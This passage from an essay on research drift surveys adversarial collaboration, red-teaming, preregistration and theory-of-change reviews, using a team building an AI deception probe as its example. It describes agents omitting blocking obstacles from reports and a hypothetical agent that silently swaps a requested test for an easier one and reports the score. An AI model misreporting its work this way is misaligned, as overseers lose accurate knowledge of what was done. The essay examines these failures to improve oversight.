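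Lyles and Mitroff also surveyed senior executives at large American companies and analysed 91 complete replies, each about one recent problem. Executives who reported more political pressure and conflict reported less open-ended exploration of the problem. Political factors explained only 14 per cent of the variation, and the executives were describing their own conduct, but the result somewhat supports discussing symptoms before anyone has a solution to defend.

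There is little evidence that the exercises themselves work. Baer and colleagues report that their process succeeded at a consumer products company, a health-care system and the business school, where the whole faculty backed the new programme, but they say this is not scientific evidence. Most of the success they describe is acceptance by managers or colleagues. In their 2012 article, they call acceptance a risky measure because people who want it may withhold controversial formulations. This is a serious drawback for detecting drift, since "we have been working on the wrong problem" is a highly controversial formulation.

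Controlled experiments are rare. *The Impact of a Structured-Argument Approach on Group-Problem Formulation* (Niederman and Desanctis, 1995) compared two methods of formulating a problem in 29 student teams, too few to detect anything but a large difference. *Looking at the Trees to See the Forest* (Park, Baer and Nickerson, 2025) describes experiments with working adults, middle managers and senior executives. According to a later article with the same title, people formulated problems most comprehensively when they attended to concrete details first and then thought abstractly. For the probe team, this would mean reading some transcripts of deception before discussing what deception is.

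*Getting to the Root of Things* (2022) defines "comprehensively" narrowly, as the number of relevant, non-redundant causes a person identifies. This is better than counting objections of any kind, because each cause has to explain something. But a team could do very well on this measure by finding nine causes of a low probe score while still working on the substitute problem.

In *A Protocol Mechanism for Solving the "Right" Strategic Problem*, Cummings and Nickerson (2024) hypothesize about when the error of the third kind is likely, derive three criteria for a procedure to prevent it, and illustrate their own procedure with one case study. They leave testing whether the procedure reduces errors to later research.

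### From managers to researchers

These cases are useful because managers, like researchers, work for months on problems that can be defined in several ways, and have careers and budgets that depend on the definition. A case study of managers can suggest how researchers might come to define a problem badly, but it cannot show how common this is among researchers or what would have happened without the exercise.

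The two groups differ most in how they find out they were wrong. Kilmann and Mitroff point out that a company that has solved the wrong problem can still notice the original one when it evaluates the results. If the business school had only added finance courses, recruiters might have kept complaining that its graduates could not communicate. The probe team gets no such complaints, because its weekly score and its reviewers' judgments are both based on the substitute problem. Researchers therefore probably return to the problem statement less often than Lyles's managers did, even if they get it wrong just as often. The probe team could get similar feedback by asking someone who monitors deployed models, every few months, what the probe would let them catch that they now miss.

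## Adversarial collaboration between researchers who disagree

Many researchers have rivals who think their experiments measure the wrong thing. Usually the rival publishes a critique, the original researcher replies, and both carry on as before. In an *adversarial collaboration*, they run a study together after agreeing on the design and on what each result would mean. The study therefore includes authentic dissent, and the dissenter helps choose the measurements.

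According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration because he was frustrated by debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them.

### The protocol

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol based on one that Kahneman had written. Later advocates often add a preliminary step, in which each side describes the other's view until the other side accepts the description. The main steps are then:

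1. The opponents agree on a first study. A colleague whom both trust, the *arbiter*, can collect the data and settle disputes.
2. Each side tries to name results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret results that went against its theory. The arbiter records these predictions so that nobody can misremember them later.
3. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.
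4. The opponents publish a joint article, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

The second step could expose research drift before anyone collects data. Suppose the deception team invites a critic who doubts that a model told to say something false is deceiving anyone. The team proposes to test its probe on a new set of instructed falsehoods. The arbiter asks what score would persuade the critic, who says none would. A critic who was just being stubborn might say the same, so the arbiter also asks what experiment would be persuasive. The critic suggests testing the probe on models that mislead people without being told to. A devil's advocate could raise the same objection, but the team could overrule it and keep its design, whereas in an adversarial collaboration the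 team needs the critic's agreement to go ahead.

### Experiments that measured something else

Mellers and colleagues believed their method was new. The psychologist Edwin Locke told them that he and two "antagonists" had done something similar in 1988, so the journal later printed an *Erratum* (2001).

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people are more committed to goals, and perform better, when they help to set them. Erez argued that they are, while Latham argued that participation made little difference, and both had experiments to support them. *It Was Science at Its Best*, an article from SIOP, a society of organisational psychologists, describes how they reviewed each other's studies and then ran a series of experiments with Locke as mediator.

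Much of the conflict came from how the experimenters assigned goals to people who had not helped set them. Erez's experimenters stated the goal curtly, while Latham's gave a reason for it. An assigned goal that came with a reason worked about as well as one that people had helped set. Erez's experiments were meant to isolate the effect of participation, but they also picked up the effect of assigning goals without explanation. Each researcher probably considered their own way of assigning goals normal, so neither saw that it mattered until a rival read the procedure closely.

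An adversarial collaboration on income and happiness found an even clearer mismatch. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 survey responses and reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. Killingsworth had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to report how they felt. Average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond $200,000, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain.

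Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They suspected that the plateau existed only among unhappy people, and Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, report that it did. These slopes show how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income:

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
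|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

All these differences are small. Median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale.

The 2010 study had missed the continued rise among happier people because it used yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt happy, enjoyed themselves or smiled a lot the day before. At high incomes, the average score was 89 per cent of the maximum, so the questions could not distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a test that nearly all healthy elderly people pass, which measures dementia rather than intelligence. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, although they called it happiness. Their finding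 was therefore that unhappiness stops falling at about $75,000, which implies nothing about people who are already happy.

This closely resembles research drift. Two eminent researchers with good data had answered a different but related question without noticing. One of them had helped write the 2002 account of how people substitute an easier question for a harder one, but knowing about substitution evidently did not protect him from it.

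Killingsworth had already questioned in 2021 whether yes-or-no reports about the previous day captured people's feelings, so the collaboration deserves only part of the credit for finding the problem. But it narrowed his general doubt to a specific fault, and Kahneman co-authored the correction. Killingsworth also had to correct his own work, because he had analysed averages and missed that the spread of happiness changes as income rises.

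### An accusation that mostly failed

Rivals can also be wrong about what an experiment measures. The 2001 collaboration tested an accusation of this kind, about an experiment that described a character called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like her are bank tellers, or how many are bank tellers and active feminists. The second number cannot be larger than the first, but among participants who saw only one of the questions, the average answer was higher for the second. Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought this happened because people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

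Ralph Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". If participants read it that way, their answers were not errors, and the experiment had measured how they understood the word "and". Hertwig predicted the effect would disappear with the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman predicted it would remain.

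Mellers collected the data from American students. In the first experiment, each participant also estimated the size of an irrelevant group, such as high school teachers, and Kahneman's prediction held. Hertwig removed the irrelevant group in his extra experiment, and his own prediction held. In Kahneman's extra experiment, he added five irrelevant groups and had participants rank the groups first, and the effect he had predicted returned.

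| Experiment | Irrelevant groups | "Bank tellers" | Combined, with "and" | Combined, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The accusation mostly failed, because clearer wording made no significant difference in two of the three experiments. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" for those two. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor but thought it too early to rule it out when irrelevant groups are present. A later replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, supported Kahneman's view of the wording. Its entry in FORRT's replication database, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, nevertheless lists the outcome as mixed, because the effect appeared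 for Linda but not for a second character, James.

The most surprising result was that the irrelevant groups changed how people answered the question about Linda. Both sides had included one in their earlier experiments without expecting it to have this effect. Hertwig's objection was mostly wrong, but testing it led both sides to discover this problem with their method.

Most checks on drift leave the team to decide whether an objection is a false alarm. In an adversarial collaboration, the team and the critic can test the objection with an experiment that the critic has agreed is fair.

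### Tests that both sides can accept

The best-known recent adversarial collaboration compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a system integrates information, and the theory's proponents locate consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

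Proponents of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, joined a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium, in preregistering the study's design, the conflicting predictions and how they would interpret each outcome. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report results from 256 people who looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time. The consortium recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and electrodes inside the skull.

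*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) explains that the results did not fully support either theory's central predictions. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared. The researchers did not find one, although the same sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, so the equipment could detect such a response. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronisation within the back of the brain, which they did not find either. The consortium declined to name a winner.

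Agreeing on interpretations beforehand did not prevent a dispute. After the first results came out in 2023, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* remarked that if integrated information theory had not won, its rival, global neuronal workspace theory, had certainly done worse. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Proponents of workspace theory later published their own reading of the data. A prior agreement can hold the participants to their predictions, but it doesn't bind the rest of the field, and participants can still argue about how much a failed prediction matters. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare the same theories in monkeys and mice.

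*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's main lesson is about measurement, partly because some other theories share the prefrontal prediction. Confirming that prediction would therefore not have singled out workspace theory. The experiment did not show, however, that either side had been measuring the wrong thing in its earlier work.

The need for agreement can lead researchers to study a substitute problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness called INTREPID, warns that researchers look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction. Some theories can make one only with extra assumptions, and the compromise may test something peripheral to all of them. Because the INTREPID researchers say this openly, it isn't drift on their part, but a less careful group could easily forget that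 it had compromised.

The probe team and its critic might agree to test whether the probe works on longer role-play scenes simply because both have a prediction about that. Before the test starts, the arbiter should ask each side how much of its position it would give up if its prediction failed. If both answer "very little", the test doesn't address their disagreement.

### Opponents who share a framing

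Two opponents can also both fail to notice that their analysis answers a different question from the one they asked. "Do larger incomes make people happier?" is a causal question, but the income collaboration compared different people with different incomes and did not adjust for anything else that might affect their happiness. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that such data cannot show that a higher income relieves anyone's suffering. The analysis also does not follow a fixed group of unhappy people. The 15th percentile of happiness is made up of different people at each income, and someone whose income rose might move up or down the ranking.

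Killingsworth and colleagues said that they were only describing associations and that they used words like "gain" for convenience, so they partly disclosed the change of question. However, they also wrote that the suffering of the unhappy group "diminishes as income increases", and Rohrer and Wenz note that media coverage readily jumped from the statistics to claims the data could not support. The collaboration found that one measure had captured unhappiness instead of happiness, but it still answered a causal question with an association. Neither opponent had much reason to object, since both of their original papers relied on the same kind of comparison.

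Critics also questioned the reconciliation. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study rather than estimating it from the new data. When he let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found no strong evidence of flattening. Bennedsen (2023), in another paper called *Income and emotional well-being*, argues for a plateau at around $200,000. Arslan calls the joint account "conciliatory", and opponents who have worked together for a long time may well be drawn to an answer in which both were partly right. The point about the mislabelled scale is better supported, because it depends on how many people gave the highest possible answers in 2010, not on where the threshold lies.

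Testing a third theory in the same study would help. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, in *Creative destruction in science*, recommend testing several competing theories at once, with large samples and preregistered predictions, so that even a result that supports none of the original theories is informative. The theories' main proponents don't have to consent, but the researchers still have to think of the extra theory.

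### Do participants change their minds?

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) gives the most systematic count of belief change in adversarial collaborations. They searched for published adversarial collaborations in 2022, added a few others they knew of, and contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects took part in a survey or an interview. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers.

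Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent's view more than their own, and five people complained that their opponent had not changed their view enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

They reply that many theories in the social sciences hold only in certain circumstances, so the most useful outcome is often to learn when each side is right. One arbiter thought both sides had tended to exaggerate beforehand. The goal-setting case fits this description well. But people protecting their reputations might also agree on a result that favors neither side, and a survey of their recollections cannot distinguish the two explanations.

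Researchers outside an adversarial collaboration may be easier to persuade than its participants. Tierney and colleagues cite prediction markets in which researchers lost confidence in a finding after a failed replication. An adversarial collaboration could therefore correct a field even if its participants barely change their minds. This would help a team that has drifted less, because the team itself has to change what it is doing.

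For detecting drift, whether participants notice something about their own methods matters more than whether they abandon a theory. One person surveyed by Isch and colleagues discovered that their own team's analytical decision had partly caused the conflicting results. Another said that having to justify choices helped them see which ones might look arbitrary to a different team. Many participants came away more sceptical of behavioural science, apparently because they had seen how much a result can depend on unstated assumptions in the design. Isch and colleagues did not count how often a collaboration revealed that an experiment had measured the wrong thing.

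### The cost, and who agrees to take part

Most participants found adversarial collaboration harder than their other projects, mainly because they had to discuss every choice of method at length. It can also be very slow. The Cogitate Consortium published its protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), more than two years before its main results paper.

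Advocates answer that the extra work comes early and can save time in peer review and in arguments after publication. In the survey by Isch and colleagues, participants most often reported no personal conflict. Most rated the result better than their other work, and nobody rated it worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

Everyone who responded to Isch and colleagues came from a project that had reached publication or was close to it. They also contacted people from a collaboration that had broken down, but nobody who had abandoned one replied. Researchers who suspect that their theory is weak may refuse to collaborate. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main proponents decline, and having journals or conferences identify disputes and assemble teams. These measures would widen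 the choice of opponents, but somebody must still notice the disagreement first.

The probe team could easily recruit researchers who build rival probes, but those researchers also accept instructed falsehoods as a substitute for the original problem, as does the dissenter who only wants to read a different layer of the network. A critic who rejects that substitute would be more useful but may see little point in a joint study of probes.

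Researchers who disagree can collaborate without running a full experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, had people who disagreed about AI risk discuss their views and make forecasts. The probe team could do even less and spend an afternoon with its critic on the first two steps of the protocol. Each side would write down which results it would accept as evidence that the probe detects deception. Nobody seems to have tested this shortened version, but the team could try it before collecting another set of instructed falsehoods.

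## Red-teaming one's own research, alone, with critics and with AI models

A team that can't find a willing rival can still look for flaws in its own project or pay other people to do it. Red-teaming began as a military exercise in which a red team attacks something and a blue team defends it, according to FORRT's *Red Teams*, a short entry on open science. In research, the red team looks for errors in a study's materials, code and writing. Unlike the opponents in an adversarial collaboration, these critics don't need a theory of their own, so they are easier to recruit.

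### Attacking one's own project

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper by Smith and colleagues on deception detectors, has published detailed advice on how researchers can criticise their own work. In *My Research Process* (2025), he estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He thinks that resolving to be more sceptical rarely helps, because too little scepticism feels just like doing research, so researchers have to build scepticism into their routine.

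Nanda suggests that researchers exploring a topic keep looking for other explanations and assume that the right one is probably something they haven't thought of yet. They should try to falsify each belief soon after forming it. When they test a hypothesis, they should ask whether the result was more likely under that hypothesis than under a rival one. Nanda also suggests finding the assumptions that make a direction look promising and running the quickest, crudest experiment that could refute them.

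The probe team could have done this in its second week. Transcripts of uninstructed deception are scarce, but even ten would have given the team a crude test of its assumption about instructed falsehoods.

Most of this advice protects the answer to a question and not the question itself. The part most relevant to drift concerns goals. Nanda writes them down at three levels, for the coming months, weeks and days, and regularly checks progress against them. His prompts for a weekly review include "What is my goal right now?" and "Am I missing something?" The probe team's goals might have looked like this:

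| Level | First week | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (months) | Find out whether activations reveal that a model is deceiving its overseers | Build the best probe for false statements |
| Sub-goal (weeks) | Collect examples of strategic deception | Raise the score on long statements |
| Objective (days) | Write ten role-play scenes | Try a different layer of the network |

Six months into a project that has drifted, the objective serves the sub-goal and the sub-goal serves the goal, so a team that asks only what its current goal is will find nothing wrong. It has to reread the list it wrote in the first week to see the drift.

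Nanda has also advised new researchers to work in short sprints and hold a post-mortem after each. This gives them more chances to look back, but a post-mortem on a two-week sprint will mostly be about whether the sprint met its own objective.

Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, blames ordinary limits of human thinking for much of what goes wrong in research. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Bishop (2020) writes, "Bad science is usually done because somebody mistook it for good science." She thinks people are reasonably good at weighing evidence they are given but worse at deciding which new evidence to gather. In a 1979 experiment she cites, people had to work out which of two islands a pot came from. Given a choice of what to find out, they tended to pick information that could not settle the question. Similarly, the probe team analyses its scores carefully but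 has collected scores that don't bear on its original question.

One of Bishop's remedies is a premortem on a study's design, to encourage dialogue and criticism. Another is triangulation, which means studying a question with several methods that have different weaknesses.

All of this is expert advice. Nanda writes that it is surprisingly effective to ask people whether they are doing the best thing for the project's goals, but that is a mentor's impression. None of the premortem experiments described earlier tested the exercise on a study design.

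### Paying for criticism

In 2020, the psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a manuscript for red-teaming when they were ready to submit it to a journal (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020, *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*). Twenty-two people responded to a call for critics, and the organisers randomly selected five to cover the psychology of emotion, study design, statistics, computational reproducibility and a "wildcard" category. Each critic received $200 and had three weeks with the manuscript, materials, data and code. The organisers also gave money to charity for every new problem that a neutral arbiter, Ruben Arslan, judged critical.

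The critics filed 107 reports, and Arslan found 18 separate critical problems in them, five of them major. Two of the major problems were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation (what experimenters deliberately change to study its effects). The other three were an inadequate power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test and missing information about the sample. The minor problems concerned the reproducibility of the code and unclear descriptions of the procedure.

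Almost everything the critics found was about method or reporting. The two limitations of the manipulation came closest to the research question, because an experiment that manipulates the wrong thing answers a different question. Nobody reported that the study had drifted from the problem its authors set out to solve, but it may not have drifted.

The rules also gave critics little reason to look for drift. Arslan offered $100 for a problem that might invalidate the study's inferences, but a study that has drifted to a substitute problem can still draw valid inferences about that problem. Four of the five critics had a technical specialty to cover, and the fifth, the wildcard member, spent most of the review on the code.

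Coles and his co-authors, who had asked for the criticism, held the paper back and began a new study to address some of it, which is an unusually strong response. Lakens and Tiokhin's only firm conclusion from the trial is that red-teaming a study is feasible. They would prefer a red team to join at the start and criticise every stage, since this one found problems that could have been fixed easily before any data were collected.

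ERROR, a later scheme at the University of Bern, is similar but pays more. It plans to check 100 publications over four years, according to The Publication Plan (2024). Reviewers can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs per publication, plus up to 2,500 more depending on the scale of the errors they find in data, code, statistical analyses and citations.

A team worried about drift could give one critic the original proposal and the latest draft and ask for a report only on whether the draft answers the question in the proposal. The team should pay its top rate for finding that the draft addresses a different problem, because otherwise the critic will earn more by looking for errors in the code.

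### How much reviewers miss

Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to measure how many reviewers catch. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who reviewed it commented on an average of two. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, ran a similar test on 607 of the journal's reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first test paper, and a short training course made little difference.

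These results support using several critics. If each of five reviewers independently had a 29 per cent chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one would notice it is 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82 per cent. This calculation does not apply if all five accept instructed falsehoods as deception, because their chances of noticing an error that rests on that assumption are not independent.

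The planted errors were mostly faults of method, analysis and reporting. The one closest to drift was in *Who reviews the reviewers?* (Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, 1998), which used a fictitious manuscript on a drug trial. Of the reviewers, 68 per cent did not realise that the manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions. A drifted paper has the same fault if its title still names the intended problem, as when the probe team calls its lie detector a deception detector.

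If the team has also rewritten the title and introduction around the question of whether a probe can detect false statements, the paper's positive result answers its stated question, and a reviewer sees no sign of drift. Even a reviewer who catches every other error should then have a hit rate for drift close to zero.

### Language models as critics

A language model can read every draft, which a paid critic is unlikely to do. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors, and only 6.1 per cent of the problems it reported were among the known errors.

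Results later that year were much better. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83 per cent). Part of the difference comes from scoring, because Son and colleagues counted a report as wrong if it did not match a known error, though some of those reports may have identified real errors that nobody had noticed. Newer models probably do better still.

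But Bianchi and colleagues deliberately confined the checker to mistakes that can be verified objectively, such as those in formulas, calculations and tables, and left out matters of judgement, including whether the work is important. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether the checker would notice that one problem had been substituted for another. Some models' failure to predict the cruxes of their own forecasts is another reason for caution.

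A model would have an easier task if the team gave it the original question. The team could supply, for example, its proposal from January and its draft from June, and ask, "What did we set out to learn that this draft does not tell us?" The model would then be comparing two texts, which models are good at. A broader question such as "What is wrong with this project?" tends to produce a long, generic list of little use. The team could run the comparison every week at almost no cost.

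Nobody seems to have measured how often this would detect drift or how often it would raise a false alarm. False alarms would need particular attention, because almost every paper differs somewhat from its proposal.

### When an agent does the research

Language models increasingly carry out research as well as criticising it, so drift can begin with a choice that no human made. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which success metrics to focus on and which information to prioritise. Choosing a metric was also one of the steps in the probe team's drift.

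An agent may also leave a change out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, describes two new models that performed about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

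Suppose the probe team's leader asks an agent to test the probe on transcripts in which a model misled someone without being told to. The file of transcripts is missing, so the agent generates a set of instructed falsehoods, runs the probe on those and reports a score of 0.96. The leader now believes the probe has passed the one test that mattered. If the agent had reported the missing file, the leader would have known that the requested test had not been run and could have decided what to do.

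A review meeting is unlikely to catch this, because everyone there has read the same incomplete report. Someone has to compare what the leader asked for with what the agent ran. An automatic log of both would make that possible and would be more reliable than the agent's own summary.

### Why the original question needs a date

Every check in this section works better if somebody can say what the project was originally for, but memory of this is unreliable. Bishop draws on Frederic Bartlett's finding that people reconstruct what they remember, filling gaps with what they already know and losing details that don't fit. After six months of measuring false statements, the members of the probe team may sincerely remember that as the original plan.

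Clinical trials provide the best measurements of what a written record can reveal. Before a trial begins, researchers use a protocol or public registry to record its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. *Outcome switching* means reporting a different primary outcome in the published paper without disclosing the change. Anyone can detect it by comparing the paper with the protocol or registry entry.

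*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared protocols from Danish ethics committees with the published papers. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) used public registries for the comparison. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked new trials in five leading medical journals as they appeared and wrote to the journals about any discrepancies.

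| Study | Trials compared | What the comparison showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 102 | 62 per cent had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome |
| Mathieu and colleagues | 147 | 31 per cent had a discrepancy in the primary outcome |
| Goldacre and colleagues | 67 | 87 per cent had discrepancies, in primary or other outcomes, that called for a correction |

These percentages are not estimates of drift. A trial designed to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks has changed its question if it reports that the drug lowers cholesterol, but a trial that reports pain after six weeks instead of twelve has barely changed its question. Some researchers also change outcomes knowingly. Mathieu and colleagues could tell which way the discrepancy worked in 23 of the trials they examined, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

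Chan and colleagues surveyed researchers about whether their trials had any unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although comparing the tr
 documents showed otherwise. Some had perhaps forgotten, and others may not have wanted to admit it. A self-review that relies on the team's own account of what it set out to do could fail for the same reasons.

The record has to be specific, and somebody has to act on it, because making a substitution easy to see doesn't ensure that anyone will correct it. Mathieu and colleagues could use only 147 of 323 trials because the rest had not been adequately registered, with a clear primary outcome, before the trial ended. Goldacre and colleagues sent journals 58 letters about discrepancies. The journals published 23, and some editors disputed the comparisons.

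Psychologists have adopted a similar practice, *preregistration*, in which they file their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. In a *Registered Report*, which Bishop recommends, a journal also reviews the question and method before the researchers collect data, and commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of Registered Reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, so the format may not account for the whole difference. The comparison also concerns biased answers rather than substituted questions. The format's main attraction as a check on drift is that outsiders examine the question early and keep a copy of it.

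A record made too late is no help. If the probe team preregisters its next experiment in the sixth month, it will record a hypothesis about false statements and then test it faithfully. Even a preregistration from the first month could omit the intended problem, since the usual forms ask about hypotheses, measures and analyses. The team needs to add a few plain sentences, with a date:

> We want to know whether a model's activations reveal that it is deceiving its overseers. A probe that detects only falsehoods we told the model to state would not answer this.

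The team can change its recorded question whenever it likes, as long as it adds a new dated entry and keeps the old one, because a declared change isn't drift. Researchers doing exploratory work could object that they can't commit to a question before they know what they will find, but the record doesn't require them to. Nanda expects people to deviate from their plans a great deal, and Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind has publicly announced a large change.

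### Agreeing with a conclusion for a different reason

Outside critics can also show that a conclusion does not rest on the evidence offered for it, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. The report argues that misalignment in Anthropic's models poses a low risk of catastrophic harm. Its eight numbered claims include that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm.

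In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

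The case is relevant to research drift, though nobody accused Anthropic of it, because a team could easily hear "the reviewers agree with us" and stop listening. If the risk is low because the models are well aligned, it may stay low in more capable models with the same alignment, but if it is low because the models are not capable enough to do much harm, the reassurance lasts only until they are. Similarly, if a critic agreed that the probe team's model is safe to deploy because it is too weak to deceive anybody, that would not be evidence that the probe works.

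Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The risk report also includes a review of the misalignment case by Claude, Anthropic's own model. That review may have caught some gaps, but if Claude were misaligned, its opinion would be least trustworthy on the question of misalignment.

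In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development. Many of the criticisms were about method. For instance, the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. But METR also objected to the question itself, because the argument overlooked how much a model could speed up AI research before automating it fully. "Can the model automate research?" is easier to answer than "Is the model making research dangerously fast?", and a reassuring answer to the first could hide a worrying answer to the second. Because of other evidence, METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low.

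The August report has an updated threshold for automated AI research, though this doesn't prove that METR's objection prompted the change. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers had extensive non-public data and also assessed acceleration. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. They could make the second judgement because Anthropic had written down in advance what would count as a warning.

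## Theory-of-change reviews in AI alignment groups

Some AI alignment groups ask researchers to write a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which they expect a piece of research to lead to the outcome they want. It records what a project set out to learn, as a dated question does, but also how the answer would help. A team that rereads it may therefore notice that its results no longer lead to the intended outcome.

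### The review step by step

The field has no standard procedure, but these steps combine what several of its groups ask for:

1. Name the final outcome as an event outside the research group.
2. Write the chain from the expected result to that outcome, beginning with what the team literally measures.
3. Mark the weakest link.
4. Say what observation would break that link and what the team would then do.
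5. Set a date to look again.

Suppose the probe team does this in its sixth month. The final outcome it wants is for overseers to stop a deceptive model before it does serious harm. In a hurry, the team might write, "Our probe detects deception, developers run it on their models, and overseers investigate the alarms." Nobody would notice the drift because of the word "deception". If the team starts with what it measures, it needs more links. The probabilities here are invented, and each assumes that the links above it hold.

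| Link | Chance that it holds | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe separates true statements from false ones that we told the model to make. | 0.95 | The score collapses on new statements of the same kind. |
| The probe also detects falsehoods that a model tells unprompted to mislead someone. | 0.4 | The score is near chance on transcripts of such lies. |
| A model that deceives its overseers does so by telling them falsehoods. | 0.6 | Models often mislead people with true statements. |
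| The probe raises few enough false alarms for overseers to check them all. | 0.7 | In a trial, overseers fall behind. |
| Overseers act on a correct alarm in time. | 0.8 | In a drill, they dismiss it or respond too late. |

The top row describes the substitute problem. The next two rows introduce the intended problem by replacing "false ones that we told the model to make" first with unprompted falsehoods and then with deception.

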